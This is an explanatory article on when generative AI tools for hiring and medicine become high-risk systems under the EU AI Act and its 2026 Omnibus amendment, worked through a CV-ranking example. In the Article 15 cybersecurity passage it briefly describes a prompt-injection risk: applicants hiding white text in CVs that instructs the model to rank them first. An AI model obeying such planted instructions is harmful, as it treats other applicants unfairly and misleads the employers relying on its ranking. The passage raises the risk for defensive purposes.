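# When a generative model used in medicine or hiring becomes a high-risk AI system

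## The two routes to high-risk status, and who is responsible

The EU AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules depend on the level of risk. It bans a few practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work without a medical or safety reason. Companies may supply *high-risk AI systems* only if the systems meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Makers of ordinary chatbots and image generators mainly have to disclose that AI is being used. The Act does not regulate other AI systems. In its FAQ, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would fall into this unregulated group.

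Suppose a developer licenses the same large language model to three companies. An office-software firm builds a writing aid that tidies up emails, a recruitment firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a medical-software firm builds a diagnostic aid that reads a patient's notes and suggests possible diagnoses. Although the model is the same, the products are classified differently because of how they are used. The writing aid is not high-risk, the CV ranker normally is, and the diagnostic aid is if medical device law requires an outside body to check it. The CV ranker and the diagnostic aid become high-risk by separate legal routes, which start to apply on different dates.

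### What the Act classifies

The high-risk class applies to systems, so the distinction between a model and a system matters. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of an online edition of the Act, defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

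That interface can be very simple. A chat assistant is already a system, and the Act has a separate term, *general-purpose AI system*, for a product that keeps the model's wide range of uses. A general-purpose model is never high-risk in itself, but nearly anything a recruiter or a doctor can type into is a system, and a system can be high-risk.

The *provider* of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. In the example, the recruitment firm is the provider of the CV ranker, while the developer remains the provider of the model. A hospital that builds a triage tool for its own wards is also a provider, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, other than for private, non-professional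 purposes. An employer who buys the CV ranker is a deployer, but an applicant who polishes a CV with a chatbot at home is not.

Most cases depend on the system's *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. That intention is established by the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, public statements and technical documentation, so a sales brochure has legal weight. Neither what the system is capable of doing nor a customer's use of it against the instructions determines its intended purpose. The Act calls predictable use outside that purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

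The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding interpretation of the rules, leave classification to the provider, supervised by the national market surveillance authorities that police products on sale. The provider is also the party that would save the most from a narrow reading of "high-risk". The draft tries to limit such readings. If a provider markets a system for every kind of task without consistently excluding high-risk ones, the Commission considers those uses intended too, even if the terms of service rule them out.

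### Regulated products: Article 6(1)

The older of the two ideas in Article 6 is product safety. The EU has long had laws on particular kinds of goods, medical devices among them, and Annex I of the AI Act lists the relevant ones. As the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out, an AI system is high-risk under paragraph 1 when two conditions both hold:

- the system is itself a product under one of those laws, or its provider intends it to serve as a safety component of such a product;
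- the product must undergo a third-party *conformity assessment* before sale, meaning that an outside body checks whether it meets the legal requirements.

A diagnostic aid sold as stand-alone software would enter the high-risk category as a product in its own right. AI that helps steer a surgical robot would enter it as a safety component, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of such a component.

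The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, changed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A new paragraph 1a in Article 6 excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, convenience, automation or quality control, but paragraph 1b still covers any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

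Those two paragraphs can conflict when medical equipment has generative features. For example, an infusion pump might have a built-in assistant that explains the menus to nurses. Paragraph 1a appears to exempt the assistant because it only helps the user. But language models do give wrong explanations, and if one could lead a nurse to set a dangerous dose, paragraph 1b arguably removes the exemption. The new exception may therefore cover few generative features in equipment of this sort.

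A product can meet the condition about third-party assessment even if no third party ever examines it. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has followed *harmonised standards*, technical standards that give a product a legal presumption of compliance. The AI Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards, or official common specifications where they exist, covering every requirement that the AI Act places on the system. Hardly any of those standards exist yet, so the option is mostly theoretical for now. Under the Omnibus, a product no longer meets the condition if it needs outside assessment only because of something like radio interference that does not affect health or safety.

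The law firm Osborne Clarke concludes in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the Commission interprets the conformity-assessment test broadly in its draft, so the first route still covers more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed.

### Listed uses: Article 6(2)

A CV ranker is not certified as a regulated product the way a pacemaker is, but it becomes high-risk because Annex III lists its intended purpose, recruitment. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It names particular uses within each area, and a system must match one of them to be high-risk by this route. Emergency patient triage is also listed, so some health tools are high-risk regardless of medical device law.

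A system that falls under Annex III is not always high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, if they meet one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers systems that carry out *profiling*, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work or health. A tool that scores individual candidates on their work history very likely does this.

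A provider who relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before supplying the system and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but according to the law firm Cooley, the EU's legislators refused and settled for a shorter form. A company that decides its hiring tool is harmless must therefore leave a record that an authority can ask to see.

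Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess conformity. The maker of a CV ranker therefore does its own conformity assessment.

Some products qualify as high-risk by both routes, for instance a triage tool that is also a medical device. Under the AI Omnibus, their providers follow the conformity assessment in the product law. The Omnibus does not set a separate start date for these products, so on a plain reading they would have to comply by the earlier of the two routes' dates.

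### Two kinds of provider, two sets of duties

The Act uses "provider" for both the company behind a model and the company behind a system, even though their duties barely overlap. This causes a fair amount of confusion.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties of a general-purpose model's provider. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, have further duties to manage that risk. Article 53 does not require the provider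 to check whether the model gives safe advice on drug doses or ranks women below men for engineering jobs.

The provider of the high-risk system must answer those questions. It must run a risk management system, govern the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, write instructions for deployers, register the system and complete the conformity assessment before the product goes on sale. The recruitment firm in the example must do all this for a product whose most important part it did not make and cannot fully inspect. Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain, requires suppliers to help and can also make a later company the provider.

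The imbalance is greater for free and open-source models. If the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free licence, Article 53 exempts it from preparing technical documentation and information for companies building on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. A small firm that downloads such a model and builds a CV ranker on it must still meet all the obligations for high-risk systems.

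When one company makes both the model and the product, it has the duties for both and answers to a different supervisor. The AI Omnibus gives the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. The AI Office could therefore supervise a hiring product that a model developer sells under its own name, while a national authority supervises a rival product that an unrelated start-up builds on the same model.

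### When the rules start

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the disclosure rules for new chatbots since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus postponed them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

| Product | Route into the high-risk class | Original start | Start after the AI Omnibus |
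|---|---|---|---|
| Writing aid | None, as long as its purpose stays at editing text | – | – |
| CV ranker | Annex III (recruitment) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic aid | Article 6(1), if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was that companies had no standards to build to. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the timeline. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed both that deadline and the Commission's extension to August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, with the rest still in development. The recitals of the AI Omnibus add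 that guidance was late and that member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the system depends on.

The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, was more flexible. The high-risk rules would have started a set period after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 16 months after the old date for Annex III systems and 12 months after the old date for regulated products. The final law dropped the link to that confirmation and made the latest possible dates the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty but removed a protection, since the rules will now start in December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready, which is a real possibility given the record so far.

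The duties for products under Article 6(1) may also change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit the Act's requirements in those areas. Makers of medical software therefore know their deadline but not yet exactly what they will have to do by then.

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The test applies to the product's type and model, so a firm that lawfully sells one copy of a CV ranker in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

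It is unclear how much this exemption helps makers of generative products, because many of them swap in a newer language model every few months and Article 3 doesn't define a "significant" design change. It does define a related term, *substantial modification*, which matters once a system has passed its assessment. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, a CV ranker released in 2027 would lose the exemption the first time its model was replaced.

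### The standing of the draft guidelines

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed this deadline as well. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that a draft came out on 19 May 2026, together with a public consultation, which closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, an online checklist for companies, still referred to a draft in September, and no final text seems to have appeared by early December.

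Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. In practice, the guidelines will probably still carry weight. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard treats them as a strong indication of the Commission's approach and notes that national market surveillance authorities are expected to follow them. Until a court rules, a provider who departs from one of the worked examples should have a good written reason. A system that an example places outside the high-risk class may still be unlawful, because data protection and discrimination law apply regardless.

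The draft mentions the postponed start dates, but its description of the exemption for existing systems is out of date. It still limits the exemption to systems on the market before 2 August 2026, while the amended Article 111(2) ties it to the new dates. A CV ranker can therefore qualify if it is on the market before 2 December 2027, and a diagnostic aid on the Article 6(1) route can qualify if it is on the market before 2 August 2028.

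## A CV-ranking tool built on a general-purpose model

A company can become the provider of a high-risk AI system without training or altering a model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example from hiring. A company licenses a chat assistant that runs on a large language model and connects its own software to the assistant through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The software puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prompt template the company wrote and sends the prompt to the assistant, which returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. The assistant's supplier has met its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model and has never sold the assistant as a high-risk system.

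Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The paper nevertheless takes a strict view of this tool, concluding that the company is now the provider of a high-risk AI system. Annex III classes the tool as high-risk, and Article 25 makes the company responsible for it.

### Why the tool falls under Annex III

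Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for the recruitment or selection of people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The company's template is for ranking applicants for a vacancy, so the tool's intended purpose is plainly selection. The tool also performs two of the listed activities. It filters applications, because an applicant who misses the shortlist is unlikely to get an interview, and it evaluates candidates, because its ranking is a judgement about who suits the job.

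The European Commission interprets both activities broadly in its draft guidelines. Analysis that affects who reaches a later stage counts as filtering, and evaluation means any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential. The tool only has to influence the hiring decision appreciably, for example by moving some applicants up the list. One worked example in the draft, very close to Schnurr's tool, is a matching system that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, "top 5" lists or labels such as "high fit". The Commission treats it as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

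The high-risk rules cover apprenticeships as well as employment. Because they use the word "selection", they also cover freelancers and other self-employed people, so a platform that ranks tradespeople for its customers needs the paperwork required for a high-risk system.

The classification depends on the user as well as the input. An applicant might give the same assistant the same CV and job description and ask how to improve the CV for that vacancy. The Commission places a tool for this purpose outside point 4(a), because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees the recommendations.

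### How the company becomes the provider

Article 25(1)(c) applies when someone changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market in a way that makes it high-risk. It expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. The chat assistant was on the market and was not high-risk until the company gave it the purpose of ranking job applicants, which is on the Annex III list. As Schnurr points out, the legal trigger is the new purpose, not any technical change. The company changed the purpose with a few paragraphs of prompt text and left the model's weights unchanged.

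If the company sends its prompts to a bare model rather than a finished assistant, it has the same duties for a slightly different reason. A model is not yet a system, so the company is building a new system and is its provider under the ordinary definition. These duties still apply if the company only ranks its own applicants and never sells the tool, but it then has the deployer's duties as well. The position is much less clear when HR staff paste CVs into a general assistant on their own initiative.

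Once Article 25(1)(c) applies, the supplier is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it has to help the company that took over. The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists what this help includes:

- technical documentation that is sufficient for assessing compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

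However, a supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The company would then have all the duties of a provider and no claim to the supplier's help under this paragraph. It is uncertain whether a line in the terms of use is clear enough, because the Commission discounts such lines when the supplier's marketing contradicts them.

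Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model, system or components inside it, covering the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. The paragraph has no exception for suppliers who forbid high-risk use. Such a supplier will presumably refuse to sign, so a company that builds the ranker anyway risks breaching Article 25(4) as well as its licence. It is therefore sensible to read the licence before writing the template.

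Article 25(4) exempts freely licensed open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. A developer that gives its model away therefore appears to be obliged to make an agreement with every company that builds a CV ranker on it. Nobody has explained how this would work when thousands of firms have downloaded the model without contacting the developer.

### Testing the four exemptions

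The company's lawyers will next look at the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3). A system that meets one of them needs no separate test of its risk. The European Commission says the exemption must be read narrowly because it removes protections for fundamental rights, and adds that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

Examples of a *narrow procedural task* include turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into fixed categories and finding duplicates. The Commission excludes from this category systems that make value judgements about the data, such as scoring it, ranking it or labelling material as "less useful".

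The next condition covers systems that *improve the result of a completed human activity*. Schnurr's tool ranks CVs before any recruiter has reached a result, so it has no result to improve. The company could instead have recruiters draw up a shortlist first and use the tool to check it. A tool that flags contradictions or spelling mistakes in the recruiters' notes might then meet the condition. One that returns a substantially different list would not, because the Commission distinguishes improving a decision from revising it.

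Systems that *detect patterns in earlier decisions* also need a completed human assessment. They may compare that assessment with past practice and report a discrepancy, which a person must then properly review. They must not derive criteria from past hiring and use them to propose a new assessment. A CV ranker assesses live applications, so it fails this condition as well.

A ranked list of applicants is not a *preparatory task*, although this is the most tempting of the four exemptions for a vendor, who can argue that the recruiter still makes the real assessment. The Commission looks at what the output contains and how close it is to the final decision. A tool that provides general background, such as the relevant legal provisions for an official deciding on a benefit, would qualify as preparatory. A tool that makes a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case would not, and a list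 that puts one applicant first and another fortieth specifically evaluates each of them.

Splitting the product into parts doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either. A developer might use separate modules to extract skills from CVs, compare them with the vacancy and sort the results, and claim that each performs a narrow task. Under the draft, modules or chains of AI agents whose joint output materially influences a decision count as one system. Only a separable function that doesn't feed into the assessment, such as sending confirmation emails, can keep its own exemption.

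### Profiling

Even a tool that met one of the four conditions would lose the exemption if it profiled people. Processing by an AI system is always automated, so the system profiles people if it uses personal data to evaluate them. The European Commission says an evaluation requires some prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

A CV ranker profiles people, because CVs are personal data and the ranking is meant to judge how well each applicant would do the job. Removing the names would not change this, since the employer can still match each CV to the person who sent it. The profiling rule alone is therefore enough to keep Schnurr's tool high-risk. The arguments about preparatory tasks are mainly useful for tools that handle CVs without judging anyone.

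The rule protects recruiters as well as applicants. One example in the draft is a system that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions and evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics in the process. It could otherwise fall under the exemption for detecting patterns, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the interviewers.

### Where the line runs between hiring tools

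The clearest contrast in the draft concerns software that writes job descriptions. When a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the system turns them into text, the European Commission considers this a narrow procedural task and exempts it. A system that receives only a general description of the position and comes up with the qualifications itself is high-risk, because the qualifications largely determine who can succeed, and deriving them from past recruitment may repeat old discrimination. A writing tool also becomes high-risk if it then compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates.

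With a language model, both versions can be the same product with different prompts. A model prompted to write up a recruiter's list may still add "degree required" because job advertisements often include it. A provider who relies on the exemption should test whether the tool adds requirements the recruiter didn't list, and probably block it from doing so.

The draft makes a similar distinction for processing job applications. Converting CVs from one file format to another, or sorting degrees into standard categories without weighting them, is preparatory. Producing suitability scores is high-risk, and so is building competence profiles that affect who is shortlisted.

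| Hiring tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interview scheduler | Exempt | It only handles logistics |
| Check of a bar membership number against the official register | Exempt | It returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed" |
| Organiser that puts CV information into a searchable database | Exempt | It does not assess anyone |
| Audit of past hiring with anonymised data | Exempt | It deals only with completed decisions |
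| Search of job boards and CV databases that returns a shortlist | High-risk | It filters and identifies candidates |
| Scoring of applicants' written or spoken answers | High-risk | The ranking determines who gets an interview |
| Background check that returns a risk level | High-risk | It profiles applicants |
| Detector of discriminatory wording in job advertisements | Outside point 4(a) | Its purpose is not to recruit or select people |

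A searchable CV database is hard to distinguish from a search that returns a shortlist. Most modern search tools sort their results by relevance, and a recruiter who types "experienced payroll manager" may open only the first ten. On the Commission's reasoning, that order is probably a ranking of candidates if the system judges how well each person fits the query. A plain keyword filter that lists its matches alphabetically has a much better claim to the exemption.

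### Why a human decision does not change the class

Having a person make the final decision does little to change how a CV-ranking tool is classified, although many vendors stress that their product only makes suggestions. In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission starts from the rule that a system's intended purpose decides whether it falls under Annex III. The tool's purpose is still to select applicants, even if a recruiter has to approve the result. Article 14 also requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so if oversight took a system out of the class, every compliant system would stop being high-risk.

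Human involvement has a smaller role under paragraph 71. It can be evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, or that the system only improves work a person has finished. With the database organiser, for example, recruiters read and compare the CVs themselves. A provider can't get the same result by adding an approval button to a ranking tool, because the result depends on how little the system does.

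An employer with 600 applications and a shortlist of 20 will probably not read the other 580, so a human decides only among the 20 candidates the tool shortlisted. In its example on background checks, the Commission notes that human review is formally part of the process but the system's output heavily influences who advances.

Some of the confusion probably comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so under that rule a real human decision can make a legal difference. The AI Act's classification rules contain no such test.

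### What the provider has to do before release

The company now has all the duties of a provider, which apply to this kind of system from 2 December 2027. The AI Omnibus left most of them as they were. Its changes mainly reduce paperwork for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small mid-caps", the next size of company up.

The company starts with *risk management* under Article 9, which continues for as long as the system is in use. It has to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. For example, a CV ranker might mark down people with career breaks or invent a qualification when justifying a ranking, and recruiters might treat the shortlist as an automatic cut-off. The company must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as it can, control those that remain, and tell deployers about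 them. Before release, it must also test the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance. If the tool handles apprenticeship applications, the company has to consider the effect on applicants under 18.

The data rules in Article 10 fit this product badly. They require training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. If a system is developed without training techniques, these criteria apply only to its test data. This seems the workable reading here, because the company wrote prompts and trained nothing. But the tool contains a trained model, so on a stricter reading the company would have to show that the model's training data meets the criteria, even though it has never seen that data and the developer has described it only in a public summary. The European Parliament and Council reworded parts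 of Article 10 in the Omnibus without resolving this. They also moved the permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, for finding and correcting bias into a new Article 4a. The permission applies only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

Under Article 11, the company must have *technical documentation* ready before release. The documentation covers the system's design, testing and risk management, and how the company used other firms' pre-trained models. For Schnurr's tool, the prompt template would be central to the design description because it is most of what the company made. SMEs and small mid-caps may provide the information on a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to produce.

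The system must also record logs automatically, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep those under its control for at least six months. The Act doesn't prescribe a log format for hiring tools. To reconstruct a ranking, the company would need at least the CVs, the job description, the template and model versions, and the returned list. The company can easily forget to record the model version when a supplier updates its service in the background.

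Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is hard to measure for a CV-ranking tool because there is usually no correct ranking to compare with. An employer learns how the people it hired performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. On cybersecurity, a provider should expect some applicants to hide white text in their CVs instructing the model to rank them first.

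Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must state the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also explain how to interpret the output and describe the human oversight measures, which the provider must build into the product.

All this has to happen within a *quality management system*, the written procedures that Article 17 requires for design, testing, data, incident reports and responsibility within the company. The original Act already scaled these procedures to the organisation's size, and the Omnibus only added a specific mention of SMEs and small mid-caps to that rule. It also extended a simplified version of the system, previously limited to microenterprises, to all SMEs without partner or linked companies. The required level of protection stays the same.

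The company then carries out the *conformity assessment* itself, using the internal control procedure in Article 43(2). It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the documentation shows compliance with the technical requirements, and that the development process and the plan for later monitoring match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and keeps the documents available for ten years.

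The provider's last step before release is to register itself and the system in the EU database, as Article 49 requires. No authority has to approve a CV ranker during this process, so the first outside examination may not happen until someone complains.

### One published standard

Self-assessment is easier with a *harmonised standard*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act, and a reference in the Official Journal then gives it a *presumption of conformity*. If an authority doubts that a company following the standard complies, it has to show why.

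The only one so far is the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It gained its legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published the reference in the Official Journal.

The only thing EN 18286 changes for the maker of a CV ranker is that the company now has a recognised way to organise its procedures under Article 17. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the announcement by the standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, says "This standard changes everything", but it also describes EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks in a wider set of standards that will support areas including risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A company that follows EN 18286 fully still has no official guidance on how accurate a ranking must be or how large a difference between men and women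 is acceptable.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has also called on the Commission to make the writing of the remaining standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). Standards are voluntary, but small providers in particular will rely on them, so it matters who influences the text.

### After release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, following a written *post-market monitoring* plan. Under the Omnibus, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start. The Commission was originally supposed to make the template binding.

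Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If monitoring shows that the ranker has systematically put women or older applicants at the bottom, the provider may therefore have to report this as well as correct or withdraw the system.

Changes to the tool can restart the procedure. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a screening system its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to decide on promotions, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Unless the original assessment anticipated these changes, they would probably count as a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider and need a new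 conformity assessment.

Smaller changes are more difficult to judge. Schnurr lists four:

- the retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, not only shop jobs;
- it retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications;
- it changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the settings the vendor provides;
- the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

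Each can change who gets shortlisted, and the answer depends largely on what the first conformity assessment foresaw. Providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write that assessment. For a tool like the one in the opening example, replacing the model is the change to plan for. A list of tests that every new model must pass before it goes live would be much stronger evidence that the provider had planned the replacement than a bare statement that the model "may change".

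### What the employer has to do

An employer who buys the tool is a deployer, with a shorter list of duties in Article 26. The employer must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that the data it puts in is relevant and sufficiently representative, where it controls that data;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk;
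- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them.

If employees can apply for the vacancies too, the employer must also inform them and their representatives before it starts using the tool. Article 4, which the Omnibus softened, covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It requires employers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

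Under Article 27, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk recruitment tool. A city council, a public hospital or a private company providing social housing as a public service would need one to rank applicants with AI, but a supermarket chain would not, however many applications it receives. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. The organisation must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

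This overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR will usually require for ranking applicants. The European Parliament and Council therefore let employers refer to that assessment or copy relevant parts of it. The AI Office must also provide a questionnaire to simplify the task.

### What a rejected candidate can ask for

Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on the output of an Annex III system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An applicant who was not interviewed because of a low ranking has a good case for an explanation. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it is most useful when a recruiter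 made the final decision, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply there.

The tool in Schnurr's example writes a justification for every candidate, but an employer who forwarded it to an applicant would be giving a poor explanation. A language model's stated reasons may sound appropriate, but they need not be the ones that produced its output. The justification also leaves out what the recruiter did with the list. A useful explanation would tell the applicant that software ranked the CVs, how far down the list the recruiters read, and which criteria counted against the application.

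This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed the classification rules and the main duties but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. However, a system only becomes high-risk through Article 6, which is among the postponed rules, so the right probably has no practical effect for job applicants until 2 December 2027.

### Fines

A provider that breaches its duties, or an employer that breaches Article 26, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. For SMEs the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000 for breaching its provider duties. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which lowered the maximum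 for one with a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million.

The Omnibus also added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the list, so a model supplier that withholds the help it is required to give can now be fined itself. A company that wrongly declares its ranker exempt can also be fined if the authority finds that it did so to avoid the rules.

Article 99(4) does not list the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment or the duty to explain a decision, so penalties for breaching them depend on each member state's own law. The AI Office has wider powers over companies that sell a hiring tool built on their own model. It can fine them for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, listed or not, and can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply with certain orders.

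## A general-purpose assistant that ends up being used for hiring

Many employers will license a general assistant for the whole company rather than commission a CV ranker, and their HR departments will start using it. Schnurr describes such a company in a variant of the hiring example. Its HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

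The Act's classification rules depend on what someone intended, so they fit this situation badly. The company that wrote a ranking template had plainly chosen a purpose for its tool. Here, recruiters are using the assistant without a template or a project, and possibly without any manager knowing what they type.

### From summarising to selecting

The HR staff's uses of the assistant vary in how close they come to selection. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that software which merely displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the recruitment category. A summary alters that history because the assistant picks which jobs and skills to mention, and an applicant whose most relevant project is left out may lose an interview. A table that compares each candidate with the vacancy's requirements goes further, because the Commission counts assessing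 a candidate's fit with a job description as high-risk. A recruiter who then asks which candidate looks strongest is asking the assistant to evaluate them.

A recruiter can go through all these stages in a single chat. With a purpose-built product, the last stage would clearly be a high-risk use. With a general assistant, classification starts from the purpose its provider defined before release, and what a recruiter later types doesn't change that purpose by itself.

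### The maker, the employer or nobody

The provider could be the assistant's maker, the employer or, if the assistant is not high-risk at all, nobody. The consequences are very different:

| Provider of a high-risk system | Maker's position | Employer's position | Applicant's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Must assess and register the assistant for hiring | Has the deployer's duties | Must be told about the AI and can ask for an explanation |
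| The employer | Must help the employer, unless it clearly excluded high-risk use | Has the provider's duties and the deployer's | Must be told about the AI and can ask for an explanation |
| Nobody | Has no high-risk duties | Has no high-risk duties | Relies on data protection and discrimination law |

The maker is the provider if hiring was among the assistant's intended purposes from the start. The maker would then have to document and test the assistant for recruitment, and presumably for every other listed use it had left open, such as marking exams or scoring credit. Setting accuracy thresholds for all of these in one product seems very difficult, so the maker would probably exclude the listed uses or sell a separate hiring edition.

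The employer becomes the provider if it has changed the assistant's purpose, under the same Article 25(1)(c) that applies to the company with the template. It is hard to decide what counts as a change. A recruiter who pastes in two CVs has used the assistant, but has not obviously given it a new purpose. If the head of HR circulates a standard prompt for comparing candidates, that looks much more like new instructions for use, and the employer has a weak case that it hasn't changed the purpose. The Act doesn't specify how many employees have to do something, or how senior they must be, before it counts as the company's decision.

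An employer in this position might also get little help from the assistant's maker. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A maker with many customers may find it impossible to monitor every use, and even one with few customers may see little of what they do. The employer could therefore have to carry out a conformity assessment on a product it can't inspect, while the maker doesn't know that anything has changed.

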